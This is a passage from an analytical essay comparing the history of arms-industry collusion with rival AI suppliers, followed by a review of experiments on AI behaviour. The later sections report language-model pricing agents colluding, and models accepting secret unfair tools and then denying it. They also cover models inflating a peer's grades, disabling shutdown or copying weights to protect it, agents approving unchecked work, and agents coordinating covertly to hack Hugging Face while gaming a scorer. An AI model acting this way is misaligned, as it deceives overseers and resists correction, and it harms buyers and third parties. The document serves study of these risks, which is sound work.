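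Shells provide a better test of competition because the government also made them. In 1926 Midvale bid $69.75 each for a batch of six-inch shells, while the government's Frankford Arsenal bid $31.74. By the committee's figures, government factories saved about $620,000 on five orders that year. Over the ten years to 1935, Frankford underbid every steel company on 35 of 71 items, and private firms matched or beat it on the rest. Frankford's bids are an imperfect guide to its costs because the government wanted to keep the steel companies in the business and may have adjusted the bids.

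A new private bidder could bring prices down too. In 1934 the Tredegar Company offered eight-inch drill shells at $62.18, against $75 from Bethlehem and $78 from Midvale. Tredegar had to take orders away from established suppliers, whereas in 1890 the Navy had offered Carnegie the established price to persuade it to start production.

A government factory can hold down prices only for the amount it can produce. *Armaments Firms, the State*, a history of British arms buying, shows that naval orders to state factories for munitions and guns stayed fairly steady between 1899 and 1914, at £1.1 million to £1.8 million a year. When spending rose sharply before the war, nearly all the extra work went to private firms, whose orders grew from £0.9 million in 1909–10 to £5.2 million in 1913–14. A faction that keeps a modest AI of its own might likewise have to turn to private suppliers in an emergency.

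### Shipyards with full order books

The three largest American shipyards made profits of 25 to 37 percent on the cruisers they contracted to build in 1927. When the Navy asked for more bids in 1929, each yard bid for one cruiser and got one, at a profit of around 22 percent. In 1933 two shipbuilders wrote down lists of the lowest bidders weeks before the Navy opened the bids. One of them admitted telling his two main competitors which ships he wanted. The committee concluded that "if there were no conversations about bidding among them, there was telepathy," though it found no written agreement.

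The shipbuilders admitted that they raised their prices in 1933 because the Navy was ordering so many ships. In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, high demand makes undercutting more tempting. But a yard with full slipways can't take its rivals' customers, and neither can an AI supplier that is short of chips.

War made the Navy's position worse. The Senate Munitions Committee describes a lawsuit over ships that Bethlehem built for the government in the First World War at an average profit of about 22 percent. The court's special master, an official appointed to examine the evidence, found no fraud. The government had known the price was high and accepted it because it needed the ships. He reasoned that seizing the shipyards wouldn't have helped, because the government needed Bethlehem's organisation as well as its buildings. Other shipbuilders existed, but none could have replaced Bethlehem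 in time.

### Patents and divided territories

Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, and Vickers, a large British arms company, divided the world into trade areas for submarines, according to a 1934 report in Papers Past. Vickers used Electric Boat's patents and paid the American company for every submarine that Vickers built. In the British parliament, Aneurin Bevan put Electric Boat's average profit at £28,467 a boat. The minister replied that Vickers used Electric Boat's patents in submarines for the Admiralty or anyone else (Hansard, 1934).

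A company that is paid each time its rival makes a sale has less reason to take that sale. Suppose X's supplier owns a patent and receives 9 from Y's supplier for each faction that Y serves. Helping a faction costs each supplier 1, as before, so Y's supplier spends 10 per customer, including the royalty, and won't charge less than that. X's supplier could charge less, but it gains nothing by undercutting a price of 10, because it loses 9 in royalties for every customer it takes from Y. Competition therefore lowers the price only to 10 instead of 1, even if the two suppliers never discuss it. An AI developer that rented chips to a rival or owned a share of it could be in the same position.

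Patents also let Electric Boat stop the buyer from becoming a competitor. At times it refused the US government a licence to build its type of submarine in Navy yards. In 1933, when two companies were bidding for submarines, one held all the patents and wouldn't tell the other what they would cost.

The chemical company du Pont had similar arrangements with Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), its largest British counterpart. An archive list from Hagley, a library that holds du Pont's papers, covers du Pont's agreements with ICI's predecessor between 1919 and 1921. The two companies divided their South American business equally, formed a joint company in Canada and made an agreement on patents. Time's *The Congress Men of Arms*, a report on the Senate hearings, describes a later agreement between du Pont and ICI to divide territories and profits. Papers Past's *Antitrust Law* reported that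 the US Justice Department sued both companies and the gunmaker Remington in 1944, alleging an international cartel.

The Senate Munitions Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) describes what commercial ties between rival companies could conceal. In 1924 German companies began making and exporting military powder in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Du Pont and ICI's predecessor knew, but du Pont did not tell the State Department. Its officials explained that the British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations. If rival AIs were relied on to report each other's misconduct, they might likewise stay silent when they shared the proceeds.

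### Arms for both sides

Bolivia and Paraguay fought the Chaco War from 1932 to 1935. The Senate Munitions Committee found that when machine guns were scarce, a seller could force Bolivia to order quickly by threatening to let Paraguay have them. The lone AI in the worked example relies on the same threat. Many companies made machine guns, but Bolivia cared about how many it could get immediately.

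Arms makers used similar tactics elsewhere in South America, in China and in Cuba. They told Colombia and Peru about each other's planned purchases. According to a competitor, a Vickers agent had just sold Peru a large quantity of arms when he boasted to Peru that he would sell Chile twice as much. Boeing's agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton and reported that the sale had helped his business with the rival government in Nanking. Federal Laboratories, an American company, offered its services to the Cuban government and two opposing factions at the same time.

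John Ball, a British arms dealer and director of the Soley Armament Company, wrote that selling a large part of his stocks "could alter the political balance of power of the smaller States". He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but a big enough stock could have changed the balance between two small, evenly matched armies.

Peace or disarmament agreements would have reduced rival states' need for weapons, and some arms companies worked against them. The committee found no record of an arms company supporting any proposal to limit armaments. American shipbuilders paid an agent who attended the 1927 naval disarmament conference in Geneva and claimed credit for its failure, though he may have overstated his influence to impress his employers. When Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, Electric Boat's vice president complained to Vickers about the State Department's "pernicious activities".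 In the worked example, both factions would do best by agreeing to use no AI, so AI suppliers would have a similar reason to oppose that agreement.

Congress banned arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay in 1934. A grand jury then indicted two companies of the Curtiss aircraft group for violating the ban.

### What the Nye Committee established

In 1933, the peace campaigner Dorothy Detzer asked several senators to investigate the arms trade. Nye proposed an inquiry in February 1934, and the Senate combined it with Arthur Vandenberg's proposal to take the profit out of war, according to Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee*. Many people suspected that arms makers had pushed the United States into the First World War, according to the U.S. Senate's short history of the inquiry. The Senate also asked the committee whether the government should have a monopoly on making arms.

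The committee held hearings from September 1934 to February 1936. It spent 38 days on naval shipbuilding alone and heard 67 witnesses on the subject. Its strongest evidence came from the companies' own letters and contracts, which showed what managers and agents had told each other at the time. Its evidence on profits was weaker because it lacked the staff to check most of the figures the companies supplied.

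It had good evidence of bribery, market sharing and lobbying. It found that nearly all the American arms companies it investigated had at times made payments that amounted to bribes to foreign officials or their friends. Some head offices apparently didn't know what their agents were doing. Licences between companies often fixed prices and reserved parts of the world for each partner. But the bribery shows that some companies were competing hard, since an agent who was sure of an order would not have needed to bribe anyone.

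The Nye Committee did not show that arms makers had caused American entry into the First World War. The committee itself concluded that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars. *Nye Committee*, an encyclopedia article, says nearly all the members concluded that the evidence did not support the "merchants of death" theory. The theory took its name from a 1934 bestseller, which The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* describes as more even-handed than its title.

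Historians usually put more weight on Germany's submarine attacks on neutral ships than on arms makers' influence when explaining why the United States entered the war in 1917. High wartime profits don't show that the companies wanted the United States to fight, because they were already profiting while it was neutral. Bethlehem, for example, had about $99 million in contracts with Britain and France through the bank J. P. Morgan alone. The companies did have an interest in the Allies' survival and ability to pay, but that doesn't show they caused the United States to enter the war. Harry Truman later called the inquiry "pure demagoguery", which is too harsh a description of the documentary evidence but a fairer one of the public claims about 1917.

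All seven members of the committee wanted strict regulation of the arms industry. A majority of four also wanted the government to own enough plants to build all its warships and make its own armour, shells and guns. They proposed reopening the government's idle armour plant. They left out aircraft because the technology was still changing quickly, a reason that would also apply to AI. The other three members feared that towns with government arms plants would press for more orders whether or not the country needed them. Congress never nationalised the industry, but in 1935 it passed a law banning arms sales to countries at war and requiring licences for exports.

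The Senate hearings also caused trouble in Britain. Papers Past's *Armaments Trade* reports that one letter suggested a friend in the Admiralty would help Vickers get a submarine contract, although the minister said he had found no sign of favouritism. A Royal Commission under Sir John Bankes examined the private arms trade in 1935 and 1936 but, unlike the Senate committee, could not make companies hand over their files. It rejected a state monopoly and recommended closer government control of private firms.

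### Which of these conditions AI suppliers share

Collusion was easier because there were few companies. The Navy had only three armour makers and three large private shipyards to choose from. Newcomers had little reason to enter, since an armour plant cost millions of dollars and might stand mostly idle. From 1927 to 1934, government orders used only about a quarter of the capacity of Bethlehem's armour plant. Only a few developers make the most capable AI, and entering that market is also expensive, but an AI developer can use the same chips to serve many customers besides the government.

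Shared patents helped arms makers collude. Licences divided the submarine market and gave Electric Boat a share of its rivals' sales. In armour, shared technology mainly made the products alike. Both Carnegie and Bethlehem had made test plates using the German Krupp process by October 1898, according to a report in Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Similar products should make undercutting more effective, but they also make collusion simpler because companies have little besides price to agree on. AI suppliers probably depend less on patents, though their models may be similar because developers use the same methods and data.

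Governments were almost the only buyers of armour, so the Navy had reason to support companies that lost a bid. Most AI developers also have civilian customers and could survive without a particular military contract. A government that buys from several of them, as the Pentagon now does, can give most of the work to the best bidder with less risk of driving the others out of business. This advantage would shrink if military AI became so specialised that only governments could use it.

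Navy suppliers could also see each other's prices after the Navy opened the bids, and some knew beforehand who would win. Stigler observed that published bids help a cartel. Governments can classify the terms of an AI contract, but an AI already working inside a government's systems might be able to read them.

The arms makers sought profit from both sides and did not try to take control of their governments. They wanted their customers to survive and keep ordering, so a company that broke an agreement risked losing years of future business. Their history is therefore a better guide to whether AI suppliers would keep prices high than to whether misaligned AIs would join a takeover, after which those AIs would no longer need customers.

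## Experiments with language models as competing sellers

The Carnegie official who priced armour plate said he set prices by looking at what his competitors charged. Researchers have now had language models set prices in simulated markets. Unlike historians, the researchers can rerun a market with one more seller or a different model and see whether the price changes.

In all the experiments, each seller is a language model with written instructions and a record of past rounds. The sellers set their prices at the same time, a formula determines how much each one sells, and the next round begins. The sellers can't send each other messages.

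### From trial and error to language models

Most of these experiments use a market that Calvano and three colleagues adopted in 2020. The goods are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, at which neither could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93.

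Calvano and his colleagues tested Q-learning, a method in which a program starts with no knowledge of the market, tries different prices and keeps a table of how profitable each one has been. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to. They answered a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again. But the programs needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever rely on them.

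In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and their own earlier notes, but not the formula for demand. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, even though the agents had not been trained to set prices.

Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit. With the version that also told them not to undermine profitability, profits came close to those of a monopoly. With the version that mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

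The agents' notes often warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then chose a substantially higher price. The August 2026 version of their paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

### When two sellers differ

In these first experiments, the competing agents were usually identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether high prices would survive if the agents differed, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination of agents ten times. A run ended when the prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

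Two patient agents, instructed to value a profit of 1 in the next round at 0.95 today, settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive level. Two short-sighted agents, instructed to value only the current round's profit, settled at the competitive price, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

Prices were 10 percent above the competitive level when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and 7 percent above it when both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. In one run of the second kind, the better-informed agent raised its price, got no response and began undercutting its rival.

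Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. The table shows how far the average price was from the competitive one.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | 0% | −29% |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models, but the GPT-5-mini pairs that differed still charged more than the identical DeepSeek pairs. A buyer who relied on such differences could therefore pay far more than the competitive price.

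A difference in model size had almost no effect on prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, prices still settled 21 percent above the competitive level, though this took 458 rounds instead of 195. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented. The smaller model eventually settled near the larger one's price, and the larger model then went slightly below it.

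The result was different when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Keppo and colleagues first trained the program against a copy of itself. When it then faced the language model, prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold a steady, higher price, but the program kept jumping between prices instead of following. Because prices never settled, the percentages are based on the lower of the two prices in the last round, so the average price was somewhat higher.

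Evidence from real markets offers some support for this finding. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, and reported prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level. These percentages are too low, so collusion faded less with five agents than the 3 percent suggests. All three use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the same demand formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

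| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | never |

By this measure, four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. Three kept them even further above it, at 2.00, which is exactly what a single owner of all three firms would charge. The five-seller figure is again the lowest price in the last round, so the average was higher. Having more sellers did make it harder to settle on a price. In theory, the agents were patient enough to sustain high prices even in the larger markets, so they probably had difficulty finding a common price.

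A third seller had the opposite effect in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, given the wording that had led to the highest prices in the GPT-4 experiment, charged an average of 1.73. When Garra added a seller that picked a random price close to 1.47 each round, the agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.39. Keppo's third seller had joined in a price rise, but this one could not. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only seven runs for each set of instructions, but the result suggests that a new supplier helps buyers more if it doesn't adjust its price to what the others charge.

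### Models from different developers

Real suppliers would probably use different models. Lee tested the effect of mixing models in markets of four sellers, using the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. Some types of market had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Each type ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

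The four models behaved very differently when they faced only copies of themselves. Lee measured the share of the extra profit available from collusion that sellers captured, where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit. Claude markets averaged 79 percent, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets averaged −15 percent because the agents set prices too high, not because they competed. Their average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price of 2.05 and drove away many customers.

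A high price does not prove that the agents have worked out how to collude profitably. In 4 of the Gemini agents' 20 runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Sellers captured an average of 31 percent of the extra profit in the mixed markets, compared with 40 percent in the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together captured 92 percent, more than either model did in single-model markets. The market with all four models was much closer to competition. Its sellers captured 2 percent, and the average price was 1.41.

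The models' opening prices help explain this. Gemini agents always started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds or so and then mostly stopped reacting, so a market with two Gemini agents tended to settle at high prices. In the market with all four models, the single Gemini agent had three rivals that usually started lower. These explanations fit the pattern, but no individual mixed market differed significantly from its single-model equivalents on Lee's main test after he corrected for making seven comparisons.

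Lee and Keppo both found that some differences between sellers do not stop collusion, and that one model can lead others to a high price. But the leader does not always gain the most from it. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini agents charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That six-cent gap gave the DeepSeek agents a larger profit, and the Gemini agents seldom responded to a new price cut by cutting their own prices.

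Prices rarely settled in markets with two or more GPT agents, because those agents kept adjusting them. This made prices unpredictable, but not necessarily low. Prices averaged 1.55 when the other two sellers were Claude agents and 2.06 when they were Gemini agents.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a market where two firms choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. According to Lee, it compared pairs of the same model with pairs from different developers, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as identical ones.

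### What the agents can see

The goods in Calvano's market differ slightly, which softens competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also tested language models under Bertrand's assumption of identical goods, which makes competition harsher.

Their agents could still keep prices well above cost if they chose a new price every round and saw the full record of their rival's prices. But prices fell close to cost when the agents worked from summaries of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds. To see which features mattered, the researchers changed one at a time in the market where the sellers' goods differed slightly. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Whether the agent named a single price or gave probabilities for several made little difference.

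This agrees with Keppo's finding that prices fall when one seller can't see what the other charges. It also means two copies of the same model may compete or collude depending on how their developer has set them up, so knowing only which model each supplier uses isn't enough to predict the price.

Bichler and colleagues also give a reason not to rely too much on differences between kinds of program to keep sellers competing. In one run, a language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after a round without one. The model matched the rule's price from the third round, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the highest price allowed. When the rival was instead a program that learned from its competitor's prices, that program stayed just below the language model's high price and took 71 percent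 of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model abandoned its high price, and both prices fell.

Keppo's Q-learning program therefore kept prices low because of how it behaved, not simply because it was not a language model. Any kind of program that follows a rival's price rise can help to sustain the higher price.

### Warnings and penalties

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra instead warned his agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. With the wording that had produced the highest prices, the average fell only from 1.73 to 1.58. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The experiments used different models, markets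 and wording, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Garra also tried reducing the agents' profits when prices stayed above the competitive level. He didn't tell the agents about the penalty, but they could see the lower profits, and their average price fell to 1.51. A government could copy this with a contract that takes back part of the payment if a supplier charges too much. The government would need a reliable estimate of the supplier's costs, which the US Navy lacked when it bought armour.

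A buyer would find it harder to prevent collusion through the models' instructions, because the supplier normally writes them. A supplier that profits from high prices has little reason to ban collusion, and the buyer may not be able to check whether the instructions include a ban.

### What this means for a faction buying AI help

These results matter most if developers let AI agents set their prices. In that case, having two AI suppliers may not bring the price a faction pays down to cost. Keppo's two patient agents set prices nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If X and Y did the same in the running example, each would charge about 29 instead of 1.

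A faction would do better to look for suppliers that behave differently, such as one focused on quick sales and another on building a long-term business. Hiring models of different sizes or from different developers would not necessarily help. The faction could also keep each supplier's price secret from the others, as far as its own security allows.

These markets are cheaper to rerun than real ones, so a faction could test the agents together before signing a contract. It would need access to the model versions and instructions the suppliers actually use, because small changes in either can alter the result.

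### Many small sales and one decisive contest

A contest between two factions differs from these markets in ways that could make collusion easier or harder. The experiments had no human buyers, only a formula that divided sales between the sellers. A faction can negotiate, refuse to buy or offer one supplier all its work. Unlike an ordinary customer, it may also pay more because it fears that its rival will get the help.

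The agents also had hundreds of rounds to learn from each other. In a contest that ends after one decision, suppliers would have no such chance and no later sales to protect. Keppo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the demand formula and tested it in a single round, and it set a price within 5 percent of the competitive level in nearly nine out of ten attempts. This suggests that AI agents selling for a developer might compete harder when the contest is about to end.

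But agents that don't know how buyers will respond may start with a high price. All the Gemini and Claude agents in Lee's markets opened above the monopoly price, before seeing any rival's price. They also expected more rounds, so their opening prices don't show what they would have charged in a single-round contest.

The agents were instructed to earn profit for a firm. They could not win computing power or freedom for themselves, and they faced no threat of shutdown. A misaligned AI might care more about what happens after the contest than about its fee, and it might be able to make explicit promises to another AI. Whether AI agents would honor such promises is a separate question from whether they can keep prices high without communicating.

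## Evidence on AI agents forming alliances with each other

The pricing agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, and most had no instruction against it. An alliance between X and Y would be harder to form. Each would have to accept the other as a partner, keep its promises when it could gain by breaking them, and work against the people it was supposed to help. If they came from different developers, they would also lack shared training and a common owner. Researchers have tested some of these behaviors in simulations, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated in a real attack.

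### Accepting a secret partner

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would take an unfair advantage they were free to refuse. The models played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and announce what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples and can briefly freeze each other. The apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river.

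The researchers offered one player a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice, either a private message channel or private hints on strategy. The researchers told the player that the tool was unfair to the other players. It worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. But when the researchers described the same tools as private and exclusive, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. When the offer raised ethical concerns, however, the larger models accepted at most 16 percent of the time.

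The models did not disobey anyone by accepting a tool, since their instructions were to survive and score as many points as possible, and a secret partner helped them do that. When the researchers removed those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 percent to 14 percent, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with downloadable weights did not change their answers. An AI that allied against its own faction would be disobeying its instructions, so these acceptance rates probably overstate how readily an AI would form such an alliance.

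Claude's refusals are also hard to interpret. It usually cited fairness, but it also refused two tools that the researchers offered to all players on equal terms, both of which Qwen accepted.

### Why one refusal matters

Any alliance among GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is between models from different developers. The table shows which partner each of the first three preferred for the hints and how often its offers led to a working alliance.

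| Model choosing a partner | Usual partner for the hints | Hint alliances formed | Channel alliances formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude (97%) | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude (95%) | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 (99%) | 97% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were willing to collude but mostly failed because they chose an unwilling partner. Gemini chose a willing partner and nearly always succeeded. One AI's refusal therefore blocks only the alliances that need that AI. If each faction has one AI, X can approach only Y, so Y's refusal is enough to prevent an alliance. X could ask another AI if there were several, although the experiment did not allow this.

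An AI that refuses to join an alliance offers more protection if it also reports the proposal. In the earlier example, where the factions would delete any AI they caught, joining the alliance was worth 22 to X, and X counted deletion as a loss of 20. Suppose Y will either join X or report it. X then expects to gain from approaching Y only if it thinks the chance of being reported is below about 52 percent. Y could therefore join nearly half of all such plots and still deter X, as long as it reported the rest.

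But an AI looking for an ally is unlikely to call its plan unfair, so Claude's willingness to accept a neutrally worded plan is a better guide to what it would do than its refusals.

### How the allies behaved

Zeng and Rudzicz tracked actual gameplay only with four small models. They compare the scores of alliances between Mistral's Mistral-7B and a model from Meta or Alibaba. In Liar's Bar, players with a private channel challenged others 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent in games without one. Their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped growing.

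The channel is better evidence of collusion than the hints, because the Liar's Bar hints told players not to challenge their partners. With the channel, players had to work out that strategy themselves. About 80 percent of their messages revealed their cards, and 74 percent included promises not to challenge each other. The drop in challenges suggests they often kept those promises, though nobody offered them a reward for breaking one.

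The researchers also made offers to four newer models, without following them into play. These are the acceptance rates:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

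Newer models refused unfair offers more often than most older ones, but most of the refusals still disappeared with neutral wording. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every offer when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one who could not see its decision.

Some models then denied what they had done. The researchers asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had accepted a tool. The models almost always told the truth when the person asking could check the record. When that person could see only the model's public statement, Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool every time, the two OpenAI models denied it in up to 47 percent of cases, depending on the tool and the penalty, and Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so its denials were not specific to collusion. A faction that wants to know whether its AI has made a deal with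 the other side would do better to keep its own records than to ask the AI.

None of this shows that AIs prefer other AIs as allies. In the tests of newer models, partners had names such as Quinn and Mike, and a model might have treated a human player the same way. Lee cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models forming networks preferred to link with similar models. This preference would favour alliances between copies over alliances between rivals, although Lee's own markets showed no such pattern in price collusion.

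### Protecting another model from shutdown

Other experiments have tested whether a model will go against its instructions to benefit another AI. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, 2026) gave models routine tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. For example, a model might have to grade a peer's poor work or clear a server that held the peer's weights. Nobody told the model to protect the peer. It learned about their past dealings from company files or a memory summary, which gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

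All eight models protected the peer at least sometimes. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown or moved its weights to safety. Some behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. They protected cooperative peers most, at rates of up to 99 percent, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

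The presence of a peer appears to have affected the models' behavior. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1 percent when it did not.

The study is a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, though some press reports, including AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety*, say that the journal *Science* published it. Kahn reported on 1 April that the team had put the paper online that week.

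Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* provides little evidence about alliances between models from different developers. It quotes a transcript in which a Gemini model calls its peer "Gemini Agent 2", which suggests that at least some models were protecting a member of their own family. The peer also made no promises and could not return the help, so the models were not bargaining as X and Y would.

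Critics suspected that the models recognised the scenarios as a test, according to anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, which may have encouraged models to act out a familiar story. In March, Google DeepMind researchers had found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not do this. The team does not claim to know why the models behaved as they did. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Song's research centre, says that "peer-preservation" describes the behaviour and does not imply any real intent.

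A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found the same general pattern, with models giving more protection to more cooperative peers. The size of the effect was within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash, they also got different results from before.

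The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which is some evidence against AIs being especially loyal to each other. If models favour whoever they have worked well with, an AI that has spent years with faction A's officers may favour them over an unfamiliar AI on the other side. The danger of the two factions' AIs forming an alliance would be greater if they had also worked together before the contest, perhaps on a joint project.

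These tests don't show whether more capable AIs would protect each other more. Larger models in one Qwen family tended to protect each other less. More time to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

### When AIs check each other

Factions might use one AI to check another, as the American government does with Agent-4 and Elara-3 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Such a check can fail even if neither AI cares what happens to the other.

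*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. Each agent must read the full log of how the other did the work before approving it. But the log is too long to send in their messages, so they should always reject. After each round, they learn whether the other's work was correct. Across ten models, agents began approving each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of runs.

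This happens because the other agent's work in Luo and colleagues' setting is correct about 87 percent of the time, so an agent that obeys the rule keeps getting feedback that its decision was wrong. Penalties for approving bad work help only if they are very large. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 point for rejecting good work. The penalty for approving bad work would then have to exceed 12 points before the agent did better by rejecting everything than by approving everything. If the other agent were right 99 percent of the time, the penalty would have to be almost 200 points.

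Luo and colleagues instead trained a model by rewarding it for having evidence, regardless of whether its guess was right. Rounds in which both agents approved unchecked work fell from 65 percent to 1 percent. A trained agent also kept refusing to approve unchecked work when its partner was untrained. Their agents were mostly copies of one model, but the same pressure could affect AIs from rival developers if each usually did good work.

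An agreement between AIs may also have no effect. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and opened a private channel between two of the agents. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude without any suggestion that they should. The evidence for this is uneven, though. In one message the researchers give as an example, an agent claims a task and proposes that the two avoid duplicating work, which could be ordinary teamwork.

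Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents often planned to collude but did not act on the plan. So if faction A intercepted a plot between X and Y, it would not know whether they would carry it out. Their actions alone could also be misleading, because a harmful choice may be a mistake. A faction would need to compare what its AI wrote with what the AI did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used a secret message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems.

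The agents also organised themselves. The one that created the board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low, and the successor gave jobs to the others.

OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the period under investigation and that the agents were trying to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. The agents were seeking a better score, and the summary gives no sign that they wanted to take control from humans or help another AI survive.

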